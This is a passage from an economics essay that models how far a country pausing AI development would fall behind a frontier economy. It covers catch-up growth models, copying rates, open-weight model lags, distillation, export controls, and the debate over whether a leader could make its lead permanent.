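No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the curve could describe only a limited period. Researchers disagree about whether growth would follow it at all. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulated an economy in which AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth became explosive within six years. Korinek and colleagues found that faster research added very little to growth by 2030, because physical tasks such as laboratory work hold it back. But they left out some of the feedback between research and automation, and they describe their figure as probably a lower bound. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a shortage of human labour, computing power or data could break the feedback loop, though higher output could also pay for more computing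 power and data.

P might not fall as far behind as the curve implies. Davidson argues that countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so P's growth would depend partly on F's size. Davidson is also unsure whether any country could stop others from copying its technology. If F reached the limits of what technology can do, it would stop growing. P would then catch up, unless F had used its lead to claim unowned resources, such as solar energy in space.

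**The latecomer outgrows the frontier.** This is the only future in which P closes the gap while F continues to grow fast. Coefficient Giving's essay says this would require growth to come mainly from ideas, which anyone can copy for free. It says growth probably wouldn't, because someone has to pay for machines and ship them. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) argues that even widespread access to a technology may not bring countries' productivity closer together, because countries differ in their capacity to use it. This is less of a concern for P, which starts with the same capacity as F.

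Forecasters don't expect latecomers to have much of a growth advantage, even if AI advances rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, in that scenario, the median expert saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10 per cent in advanced economies in 2050, and the same chance of at least 11 per cent in emerging ones. The difference is only a rough guide to P's prospects, because these are separate estimates of unlikely outcomes and most emerging economies are far poorer than P. If P grew one percentage point faster than F, it would need 32 years to make up for a two-year delay.

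## How fast copying can close the gap

In Latham-Proença's model, a latecomer stays a fixed number of years behind the frontier, so F's lead settles at e^(B×D) and never shrinks. The model leaves out what made catch-up growth possible in the past, that a country with more left to copy can grow faster. Economists have had a simple model of this effect since the 1960s, and it shows how fast P would have to copy to recover.

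### From a fixed lag to a shrinking gap

Nelson and Phelps (1966) introduced the model in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* to explain why education matters for growth. They argued that educated people adopt new techniques sooner, citing evidence from American agriculture, where better-educated farmers tended to be the first to take up productive innovations. These farmers could tell promising ideas from unpromising ones. Farmers who couldn't were wise to wait until someone else had profited from the technique.

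Nelson and Phelps proposed two models in which the best available technology improves at a constant rate and the technology firms use trails behind it. In the first, the lag is a fixed number of years, as Latham-Proença also assumes. Nelson and Phelps thought this unreasonable because the lag stays the same however profitable the unused techniques are, even though a firm with a large backlog of profitable techniques has more reason to adopt them quickly.

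In the second model, firms close a fixed share of the remaining gap each year. This share is the copying rate, φ. If φ is 0.1, they close a tenth of the gap each year, and an improvement takes ten years on average to come into use. If φ is 0.5, it takes two years.

Nelson and Phelps's second model has no source of growth other than adoption. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, applied it to countries and gave each country some growth of its own, here called γ:

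growth of P's technology = γ + φ × (F's technology − P's technology) ÷ P's technology

Let x be P's technology as a share of F's, and g the growth rate of F's technology. When x is small, P has a lot to copy and can outgrow F. As x rises, copying adds less. The share stops changing when the two growth rates are equal:

γ + φ × (1/x − 1) = g

Solving for x gives the ratio at which P comes to rest:

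x = φ ÷ (φ + g − γ)

If P's own growth matches F's, then g − γ is zero and the resting ratio is 1, so P eventually catches up completely, even if it copies slowly. If P's own growth is lower than F's, P still ends up growing as fast as F, but its level stays permanently below F's, because copying has to supply the missing growth and can do so only while there is a gap.

The permanent gap between follower and frontier is also larger when the frontier moves faster. Nelson and Phelps pointed out that if the best available technology stopped improving, the gap would shrink towards zero for anyone who adopted at all.

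### P's recovery with copying

The numbers in this example are illustrations, not estimates. The copying rates of 0.1 and 0.5 only show how much the rate matters. The example also assumes that income rises in proportion to technology.

P resumes in year 2 with 73 per cent of F's income. Suppose its own growth immediately returns to F's rate of 18 per cent a year, and it also copies at a rate φ of 0.1. Copying at first adds nearly 4 points to P's growth, bringing it to nearly 22 per cent a year. P would draw level by year 10 if it kept up 4 extra points for eight years, but the extra growth fades as the gap narrows and is down to 2 points after five years. By year 10 P has reached only 88 per cent of F's income. The gap halves about every seven years (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by φ).

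At a copying rate of 0.5, the gap halves every 1.4 years. P's growth starts at about 37 per cent, and five years after resuming P has 98 per cent of F's income. P would effectively pass the frontier test, though it would never earn back the lost income.

Now suppose P's own growth stays at 2 per cent, so that all the gains from AI have to come from copying F. At a copying rate of 0.1, P falls from 73 per cent of F's income to 48 per cent within five years, and eventually to 38 per cent. At a rate of 0.5, it rises slightly, to 76 per cent. In both cases P eventually grows at 18 per cent a year. P needs a copying rate of at least 0.42 to avoid falling further behind F.

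If P's own growth is 18 per cent, P has resumed AI development and automation at full speed from where it left off. If its own growth is 2 per cent, P has lost the ability to advance by itself and depends on F for every gain from AI. A real country would probably be somewhere in between. With own growth of 10 per cent, P's income would settle at 56 per cent of F's with the lower copying rate and at 86 per cent with the higher one.

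P may struggle to have both fast growth of its own and a high copying rate, because the same engineers would have to do both jobs. In a simple version of Benhabib and Spiegel's model, a country whose skilled people can either invent or copy should have them all copy while the gap is large, then switch to inventing once it is small enough. If P did this, its own growth would be low for some years because it had sensibly put its best people on copying.

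Copying also shortens the time a leader can pause without losing its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models AI competition in which the country that is behind advances through its own work and through knowledge that spreads from the leader. The paper distinguishes the "calendar lag", the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from the "catch-up time", how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. In the example, F is about 21 months ahead when P resumes. If F then stopped and P grew at 18 per cent without copying, P would draw level in 21 months. With a copying rate of 0.5, it would take 15 months.

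### When the leader is too far ahead

The formula gives implausible results for countries that are very far behind. A country with 1 per cent of the frontier's technology and a copying rate of 0.1 would grow by 990 per cent a year from copying alone. Mali's record suggests that a huge backlog of technology to copy doesn't produce such rapid growth.

Benhabib and Spiegel therefore compared it with a second version, known as the logistic model, in which technology is harder to copy from a distance:

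growth of P's technology = γ + φ × (1 − x)

Copying can add at most φ to P's growth, because 1 − x can't be more than 1. If F's growth, g, exceeds P's own growth, γ, by more than φ, P can't keep up however much there is to copy, and the ratio of P's income to F's falls towards zero. If φ is larger than g − γ, the ratio settles at 1 − (g − γ) ÷ φ.

A country's distance from the technological leader could matter because the newest technology may not suit a very different mix of workers, skills and machines. Adoption may also spread through contact between users and non-users, in which case it is slow at first because few people can show others how to use the technology.

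The table compares the two models, starting from P's 73 per cent.

| P's own growth | Copying rate | Model | P as a share of F after 5 years | After 10 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.1 | Nelson–Phelps | 83% | 90% | 100% |
| 18% | 0.1 | Logistic | 81% | 88% | 100% |
| 18% | 0.5 | Nelson–Phelps | 98% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 18% | 0.5 | Logistic | 97% | almost 100% | 100% |
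| 2% | 0.1 | Nelson–Phelps | 48% | 41% | 38% |
| 2% | 0.1 | Logistic | 41% | 26% | 0% |
| 2% | 0.5 | Nelson–Phelps | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 2% | 0.5 | Logistic | 69% | 68% | 68% |

The choice of model hardly matters if P's own growth recovers, because P is never far enough behind for distance to be a problem. It matters a great deal if P's own growth stays at 2 per cent and P copies slowly. In the logistic model, P then grows by at most 12 per cent a year, while F grows by 18 per cent.

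To test which model fits better, Benhabib and Spiegel used data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. For each country, they measured the average years of schooling among adults over 25 and total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour don't account for. They then estimated a number that equals −1 if the Nelson–Phelps model is right and 1 if the logistic model is right. A country can fall behind without limit only if this number is above zero.

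Their main estimates ranged from 1.2 to 3.2, which favours the logistic model, but the margins of error were wide. They could be fairly confident that the number was above zero when they used schooling in 1960, but could not rule out zero when they used average schooling over the whole period.

Benhabib and Spiegel's estimates also implied that a country needed at least 1.78 years of average schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years, whereas 49 of all 84 countries gained ground. They acknowledge that this comparison is not a formal test, and they had derived the threshold from the same growth record. By 1995, only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the threshold, which had risen slightly.

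P could still fall behind without limit, even though no rich country is near that schooling threshold. In the logistic model, P keeps pace only if the copying rate, φ, exceeds the difference between F's growth and P's own. American productivity grew by about 1.5 per cent a year in this period, so a country with no growth of its own needed a copying rate of only about 0.015. If AI puts F's growth 16 percentage points above P's own, P needs a rate above 0.16, and a country that comfortably met the old requirement could fall far short of that.

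### How fast countries have copied

Benhabib and Spiegel's estimates imply a copying rate, φ, of roughly 0.02 to 0.07 for a well-educated country whose adults average 12 years of schooling, depending on the version of the model. At those rates, P would take between 10 and 39 years to close half the gap, even if its own growth recovered fully. The lower rate matches Barro's "iron law".

Parello and Venturini instead found that, in their data on 179 economies, the copying rate depended on how much capital a country had per worker compared with the United States, regardless of its schooling or its own innovation. That would make P's recovery depend less on its universities and more on whether it kept investing in equipment during the pause.

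The economist Robert Lucas was more optimistic about latecomers. His *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century* (2000) simulates a world in which countries begin to industrialise at different dates. Once a country starts, it grows at the leader's rate plus a bonus that increases with its distance from the leader. Later starters therefore grow faster than earlier ones did at the same stage, and the bonus fades as they catch up. In the notation used here, γ equals g, so every country that starts eventually reaches the frontier. Lucas found that the simulation fit the broad history of world growth and inequality well.

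In a later version, Lucas argued that when ideas flow freely between countries, catch-up follows simple laws whose parameters have stayed stable over time. His evidence came largely from open economies that had already moved from stagnation to sustained growth. This raises the same selection problem that De Long found in Baumol's work, although it matters less for P, which has already shown it can sustain growth. But if the parameters are stable and countries have copied at much the same rate through two centuries of inventions, P can't assume that it will copy many times faster once F's growth has risen ninefold.

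Imam and Temple divide countries into four groups by productivity relative to the United States and count how often countries move from one group to another within five years, using 1,097 observations from 1960 to 2015. This approach doesn't assume that all countries close their gaps at the same speed.

Countries in the lowest group, with less than 65 per cent of American productivity, had an 11 per cent chance of moving up within five years. At that rate, the average wait to leave the group is 44 years. The wait was 16 years when Imam and Temple ranked the same countries by capital, and about 32 years when they ranked them by schooling. Countries have evidently found it easier to acquire machines and educate people than to use both as productively as the leader does.

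At 73 per cent of F's level, P would be in the second-lowest group, which runs from 65 to 88 per cent. Over five years, 64 per cent of the countries in that group stayed in it, 18 or 19 per cent dropped to the lowest group and about 17 per cent moved up. Countries at P's level have therefore been slightly more likely to fall back than to advance, though P, unlike most of them, would be there only because it had paused.

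The waiting times are also less reliable than they appear. When Imam and Temple measured moves over ten years instead of five, the wait to leave the lowest group fell from 44 years to 30. Countries below the median in schooling and related skills waited 79 years on average, compared with 28 years for those above it, but much of this difference disappears after adjusting for how productive and rich the countries were at the start. Imam and Temple treat schooling as a marker of broader abilities and do not claim that it causes countries to catch up.

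### Whether AI speeds up copying

The resting ratio depends only on the frontier's growth advantage (g − γ) divided by the copying rate φ. If AI doubles both, the latecomer's long-run relative income doesn't change.

Before AI, an economy whose own growth is 1 percentage point below the frontier's and whose copying rate is 0.1 settles at 91 per cent of the frontier's income. At that rate, the average improvement takes ten years to come into use. If AI widens the growth difference to 16 points and the copying rate stays at 0.1, the economy's income falls to 38 per cent of the frontier's. To stay at 91 per cent, the economy would need a copying rate of 1.6, with the average improvement coming into use in seven and a half months.

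A small AI boost would require a much lower copying rate. If AI widened the difference from 1 point to 1.5, a copying rate of 0.15 would be enough, and an unchanged rate of 0.1 would leave the economy at 87 per cent.

AI could speed up copying. According to Imam and Temple, it could lower the cost of writing down know-how that exists only in people's heads, translating technical information, diagnosing production faults, and adapting the leader's methods to local conditions. Benhabib and Spiegel also mention that early adopters' successes and failures can help others adopt faster, and P would have at least two years of F's to study.

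The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) makes the most optimistic claim, that AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The claim depends on governments acting quickly to improve electricity, internet connections, skills and institutions. Taking it literally and multiplying the historical copying rate of 0.02 by ten, P would close half its gap in three and a half years, provided its own growth had recovered. If P's own growth stayed at 2 per cent, even this copying rate would leave it at 56 per cent of F's income.

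Earlier digital technology gives little support for such a leap. Computers and the internet spread around the world after 1995, and companies moved production across borders on a large scale. Yet Imam and Temple estimate that a country's average wait to leave the lowest productivity group rose from 38 years before 1995 to 56 years afterwards. The difference may be due to chance, but the estimates show no sign that countries became more mobile.

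Imam and Temple distinguish three effects of AI. It can advance the technological frontier, make skilled workers more productive, or make it easier to learn and adapt what others know. Only the last directly helps countries catch up. The other two may widen the gap, because countries that already have skilled workers and capable firms benefit most.

Imam and Temple consider two scenarios. If AI makes it easier for countries everywhere to move up, the average time a country stays in the lowest group falls from 44 years to 29. If AI mainly helps countries that already have strong skills, that time rises to 59 years, and more than half of all countries are still in the lowest group a century later. Imam and Temple chose the size of these effects themselves, and they describe the results as illustrations of a mechanism, not forecasts. They also leave out ownership of capital, trade and who collects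 the profits from AI, all of which affect income.

*AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) also finds that preparation matters. Well-prepared economies, as P would be, tend to adopt AI earlier and grow faster immediately, while less prepared ones fall behind temporarily, though possibly for a long time.

Still, P needs its copying rate to rise roughly in step with F's growth, and F has the same AI to help it grow. AI can write software and explain a new method to P's engineers within minutes, but much of what P has to copy also involves building plants, installing machines and reorganising firms. If those steps take as long as they do now, P's overall copying rate may rise far less than the speed at which it can learn new methods.

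The copying rate also depends on whether the leader lets others copy. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) models a country that lacks the capacity or will to build its own AI infrastructure and whose firms instead use foreign AI models over the internet. Its equation is close to Nelson and Phelps's, but the copying rate is the product of the speed at which technology spreads and a second factor, which represents the country's openness to trade and foreign investment or its absorptive capacity. If the second factor falls to zero because P loses access to F's technology, copying stops.

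## Buying, copying and being refused AI systems

In Nelson and Phelps's model, a single number, φ, stands for everything P does to catch up. In practice, P's companies could pay to use F's models or download models that other developers have published. They could also build their own using F's published methods, the outputs of F's models or engineers hired from F. At present these routes usually take less than a year, but F could close some of them.

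### Renting and downloading

The quickest way for P to use F's models is to pay for access. Developers sell this over the internet, so a firm in P can use a new model on the same day as a firm in F. But the firm doesn't get a copy of the model, and the developer can raise the price or close the account. The fees are also income for F. P can't buy access to models that F's developers don't release. In 2026, for example, Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release.

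If P had paused only AI development, buying access could keep D close to zero. But a government that stopped its own companies from building more capable models because it thought the models were dangerous might not let anyone import them either.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, give P more control. A firm can adapt such a model to its own data, run it on its own servers, and keep using it even if the developer later changes the terms. But the firm doesn't learn how to make another one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the full information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

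Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones depend on the test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days it took open-weight models to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. The research group Epoch AI averaged the lag from January to May 2026 on an index that combines many tests. Mozilla compared the length of tasks models can complete, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

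The table's last column shows what P's income would be if its use of AI trailed F's by the same length of time and AI added 16 points a year to growth.

| What the tests measured | Lag of the best open-weight model | P as a share of F |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, December 2026 | 93 days | 96% |
| Overall score, average for early 2026 | 4 months | 95% |
| Length of tasks | 4.4 months | 94% |
| Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 91–92% |
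| Public questions | 4–6 months | 92–95% |
| Private questions | 8–10 months | 88–90% |

The lag is longest on private test questions, probably because developers can prepare a model for a test they have seen. Businesses don't publish their problems in advance, so the longer lag may be closer to what they would notice. The lag isn't clearly shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

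Even ten months is much less than two years. If P's firms could start using downloaded models as quickly as F's firms did, P would have at least 88 per cent of F's income rather than 73 per cent.

Some American companies already rely on downloaded models from China. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on three of them, as detailed in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on one from Moonshot, and this became public only when an independent developer recognised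 the Moonshot model.

Airbnb and DoorDash have paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending statistics would miss most of this use. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model in a larger system would take six months, but said it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. A company that already uses AI can evidently change to a better model quickly. That is encouraging for a country that paused development, but it doesn't show how quickly a company could start using AI after an adoption pause.

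### What waiting saves

AI gets cheaper while P waits. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

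The cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it is falling by less than 5-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up.

Suppose a job costs a firm in F $1 million a year in AI fees when it first becomes possible, and the price then falls 13-fold a year. After two years the job costs about $5,900 a year, and the firm has paid roughly $390,000 in total. A firm in P that starts at that point avoids the $390,000, and both firms pay the same from then on. But F's firm would not have bought the AI unless it expected the work to be worth more than the fees, so P's saving is normally smaller than the benefit it gave up. P gains from waiting mainly where F's firms bought AI that turned out not to be worth the money.

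Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall in prices. Across more than 21,000 posted prices, quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year. At that rate, the job would still cost about $230,000 a year after two years. Part of the difference is probably that Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest option at each moment, whereas Zhu's index covers the wider market. Zhu also found that the cost of a completed task had stopped falling. Newer models work through a problem at length before answering, and the extra text they generate has cancelled out the lower price per word.

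Today's prices may not last either. The House committees say leading Chinese developers are bearing heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing power. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

The price falls only for a fixed level of ability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that much of the progress at the top has come from models that cost more to run. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. So when P resumes, its firms can do very cheaply what F's firms were doing two years before, but F's firms can do it just as cheaply and have moved on to harder work. To do that harder work, P's firms have to buy the newest models at the same price as everyone else.

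### Distillation, reimplementation and hiring

If P wants to build its own models again, it has to learn what F's developers learned during the pause. One shortcut is distillation, training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. Anson Ho estimates in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that this lets a developer come close to a frontier model's broad abilities with several times less computing power. Distillation doesn't take much data. Developers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with about 4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. P could start distilling as soon as F put a model on sale.

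A distilled model loses some of the original's ability, especially if it is much smaller. R1 scored 71.5 per cent on the PhD-level science test that Roodman and Bye used. A distilled model about 20 times smaller scored 62 per cent, and one about 450 times smaller scored 34 per cent. Distilled models lost less in mathematics, where even the smallest scored 84 per cent, against 97 per cent for R1. Ho warns that distilled models may do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere. Complex reasoning also seems to require a model to learn by trial and error, so P would still have to set up that training itself.

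P's developers could also work out F's methods and reimplement them. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months, although DeepMind had published little about how it worked. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. DeepSeek may have used a tenth as much computing power for R1 as OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Knowing that something is possible helps a follower, because it can then concentrate its effort on it.

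Reimplementation gives P a model it fully understands and can improve, but it takes longer than distillation. Even a developer that knew exactly what to do would need perhaps three months to train the model, while F continued to advance. Developers rarely know that much. MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese company, still use much more computing power on experiments than on training the models they release.

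P can get some unpublished knowledge only by hiring people who have it. A new employee may know about methods that F's companies haven't yet used in a product, so hiring can be faster than any other route. But hiring doesn't give P access to F's data centres, and staff tend to move to whoever pays most. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there. A country that stopped building advanced AI would probably lose researchers during the pause. It might win some back afterwards, along with what they had learned in F, but only if its companies could offer comparable pay and computing power.

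Ho doubts that all these shortcuts together could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Leaders can copy too, since followers often publish their methods. But a developer that can't reach the frontier can still stay close to it. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, yet the best Chinese models have trailed by months rather than years. If P did no worse, its models would soon lag by much less than the two years it paused. Those Chinese developers never stopped working, however, so they don't show how quickly a developer could restart.

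### When the leader refuses

F can stop selling access and stop publishing models, but it can't recall a model that P has already downloaded.

The United States has provided the clearest example of refusal by restricting China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022, under rules that it has changed several times. Chinese companies have partly got round these rules by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

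It's hard to tell how much the controls have slowed China, because nobody knows how its companies would have done without them. Ho thinks the gap between American and Chinese models has stayed roughly constant because the gap in computing power has too. Ho expects the gap between models to narrow little in the next two or three years, and possibly to widen as American companies finish much larger data centres. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu, has said the gap may already be widening.

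A lag in model quality also understates how much a chip shortage affects the economy. Parrack (2026) notes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. A latecomer that can download an excellent model but has too few chips to run it widely would have good AI in only a small part of its economy.

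Parrack thinks the United States could slow its research without giving up its lasting advantage, which is in chips rather than in its few months' lead in models. China could erase much or all of that lead by distilling or stealing American models, and American companies are not on course to protect their models from a determined state. On this view, much of what the United States would lose by pausing is a lead it might lose anyway.

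If America paused and China went ahead, American firms would depend on China's willingness to share its models. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, quoted in Smalley (2026), *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, thinks China promotes open models because it is more limited at the frontier. If he is right, China would have less reason to give its best models away once it took the lead. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has already considered restricting foreign access to them.

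If Beijing stopped its companies from releasing new models for download but let them keep selling access over the internet, American firms could still rent Chinese models and keep those they had already downloaded. But they could no longer download new ones to run on their own servers, as Airbnb does.

But China's own progress might slow if America paused. The House committees say that much of it rests on abilities that Chinese developers extracted from American models through fraudulent accounts. If American companies released nothing better for two years, Chinese developers would have nothing new to extract, and F would be less than two years ahead when P resumed. How much less depends on how heavily Chinese developers rely on distillation. Ho estimates that distillation reduces the computing power needed several-fold but not tenfold, which suggests that they could continue without it by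 using more computing power.

### Could a leader stop others from copying?

Denying one rival chips or models is much easier than keeping a whole economy's technology secret. In the Forethought essay with the explosive growth example, Davidson asks what would allow one country to leave the rest of the world permanently behind.

First, the country would need more than half of world output. If it had only a quarter, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it as if they were a single larger economy. The United States has about a quarter now, and with its allies it has more than half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson reckons that a similar change would give the United States about 70 per cent.

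Cutting off trade would be expensive at first, because no country makes everything it needs. To make advanced chips on its own, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, but still leave the leader on course to outgrow the rest. If the leader's economy then doubled every year, it would soon recover.

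The leader would also have to stop its technology from spreading, which Davidson thinks would take a large and well-coordinated effort. When OpenAI announced o1, even a graph of the model's performance made it easier for competitors to build something similar. Customers can also train another model on the outputs of one they buy access to, or take apart a robot they buy. The government would have to forbid many profitable sales, making its own country poorer in order to make others even poorer. Davidson doubts that the United States would do this to other democracies. Davidson thinks the most likely route is for America and its allies to try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending today's chip controls. A small group that had seized power might also try.

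Without such an effort, Davidson expects technology to spread widely. AI can supply unlimited expertise, but making things also takes factories, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore earn the most by selling their services abroad. For example, an American AI might teach workers in Germany to build advanced robots with machines their factory already has. Germany would then have robots that could build more robots. If several AI companies competed for the work, German firms might keep most of the profit. A ban on such sales would cost American companies a lot of revenue and could send their customers to Chinese competitors.

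The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, disagreed, arguing that ideas leak at a human pace, as people change jobs, spy on rivals or take products apart. If AI made the leader's research a hundred times faster, leaks would not speed up as much, and a product might be obsolete before anyone had copied it. Secrets would also be easier to keep, because once AI systems did the research, no employee would know enough to sell or take to a competitor, and more advanced AI could defend better against hackers.

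Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as well as invention. Copying is easier, since the copier starts with a finished product or a public description. Kokotajlo replied that this works only if the copier has AI of similar quality. During very fast progress, AI six months out of date might be far too slow. Davidson accepted that this was plausible, but thought that software progress would eventually run out and that other countries would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If factories and robots took many more years to build, those countries would still have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects industry to expand quickly while AI is still advancing, so the leader would already have most of the world's useful machinery by the time other countries' AI caught up.

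P's ability to catch up depends heavily on whether it can rent F's best AI and use it to copy F's other technology. If it can, its copying rate may rise along with F's growth, which catching up requires if P's own growth has not recovered. If F refuses, P has to copy the technology of a fast-growing economy using less capable AI. Competition within F makes refusal less likely, because an AI company that makes no robots loses nothing when its customers copy another company's robots. A company that made both would have a strong reason to forbid such copying.

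F's bargaining power also has limits. Companies such as ASML and the chipmaker TSMC have knowledge and machines that F's developers would need. If ASML were in P, it could demand access to F's AI in return. Kokotajlo thinks a sufficiently advanced AI could find ways around such companies, by poaching their suppliers or buying them outright. Davidson expects F to find it more efficient to cooperate with the companies.

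### Making a temporary lead permanent

P might copy F's technology and still never recover its position if F used its lead to take something that P could not copy or buy back.

Military power is the most serious case. Kokotajlo estimates that over the past century, a lead of 20 or perhaps 40 years in military technology would have let a small country defeat a large one. If AI made progress a hundred times faster, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of progress at the old rate. In the example of F and P, F's two-year lead equals only about 16 years of normal growth, which is below Kokotajlo's range. But income is only a rough guide to military strength, and AI could advance faster in weapons or hacking than in the economy as a whole.

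A development pause would expose P to less danger than an adoption pause, since its armed forces could keep using the AI they already had. Parrack argues that a country with far more chips than its rival could field several AI defenders for each attacker even while it held back research. But that argument applies to a pause by the United States, which has the advantage in chips. A country without that advantage would have little to make up for outdated models.

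F could also use its lead to set rules. The House committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning that customers become too dependent on Chinese technology to leave easily. DoorDash's account suggests that this dependence is weak so far, at least for software that a company can replace in months. F would have more influence if it had the only advanced AI and sold it only to countries that accepted its terms. P might then agree to restrictions on its own industry and find them hard to undo once it had caught up.

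Davidson discusses why F's allies might hesitate to join such a scheme. If 51 of 100 equal partners can combine to leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of those 51 can do the same to the other 25. An alliance might therefore prefer a rule that nobody is left behind. Davidson doesn't find this very reassuring, because a shared ideology could hold the alliance together, and a country that led on its own could prevent its regions from breaking away.

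Natural resources offer a more lasting advantage than technology, because two countries can use the same invention but not the same sunlight. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. If F were the first to collect the rest on a large scale, it could claim resources worth far more than today's entire economy. Even if P later caught up in technology, F would still own what it had claimed.

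P's loss would depend on how countries divided these resources. If F and P divided them in proportion to income when P's income was 73 per cent of F's, P would get 42 per cent instead of the half it would have had without the pause, a permanent but moderate loss. If the first to arrive could take everything, even a short delay might leave P with almost none. Davidson is unsure which is more likely. Other countries would have reason to resist a claim that threatened to make F dominant, and F might try to reassure them by promising to respect their independence.

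The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming sovereignty over any part of space, but it does not clearly settle who may use the resources there. Kokotajlo expects that whoever controls the most advanced AI and the spacecraft would in practice decide who uses them. P would therefore do better to negotiate its share before it paused, while F still needed P's agreement.

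## Rebuilding capital and computing power after a delay

Even if F shared every model and design, P would still lack the robots, factories and data centres that F built during the pause. P could download a model in an afternoon, but acquiring the machines would take much longer because P would have to pay for them out of its own income or find foreign funding. How quickly P could catch up depends mostly on how much each extra machine adds to output in a country that already has a lot of them.

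### Why countries short of machines grow faster

A workshop with ten workers gains a lot from its third drill and almost nothing from its thirtieth. Economists call this diminishing returns. A country with few machines therefore gets more from each new one than a country with many, and it grows faster even if both use the same technology and invest the same share of their income.

The economist Robert Solow's growth model, published in 1956, shows how quickly this closes a gap. Each year a country closes a fixed share of the distance to its long-run income:

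speed = (1 − capital share) × (population growth + technology growth + depreciation)

How quickly a country makes up a shortfall in capital depends partly on the capital share, which is the fraction of income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software. It also depends on how much investment is needed to equip new workers, keep up with better technology and replace what wears out. Suppose the capital share is one third and these three needs require investment equal to 1, 2 and 5 per cent of the capital stock each year, or 8 per cent in total. A country with 1 per cent less capital than its long-run level produces only a third of a per cent less, so each unit of capital produces about two thirds of a per cent more. With the same saving rate, its capital stock grows slightly faster than the long-run pace. The country closes about 5.3 per cent of its gap each year, which is two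 thirds of 8 per cent, and halves it in about 13 years.

As machines take over work from people, the capital share should rise, which slows this kind of catch-up growth. The table assumes that P resumes with 73 per cent of F's income and that the whole difference is due to missing capital. The formula is accurate only for small gaps. Larger gaps close a little faster, and the last column includes this effect.

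| Capital share | Share of the gap closed each year | Years to halve the gap | P as a share of F ten years after resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 5.3% | 13 | 85% |
| 0.6 | 3.2% | 22 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 1.6% | 43 | 76% |
| 0.9 | 0.8% | 87 | 74% |
| 1 | 0 | never | 73% |

Barro's "iron law" rate of 2 per cent a year is much slower than the rate in the first row. The formula gives 2 per cent if the capital share is three quarters, and economists often reconcile the two rates by counting education as capital, since it also takes years to build up. P would still have its educated workers after a pause, so with today's technology it might recover at closer to the faster rate.

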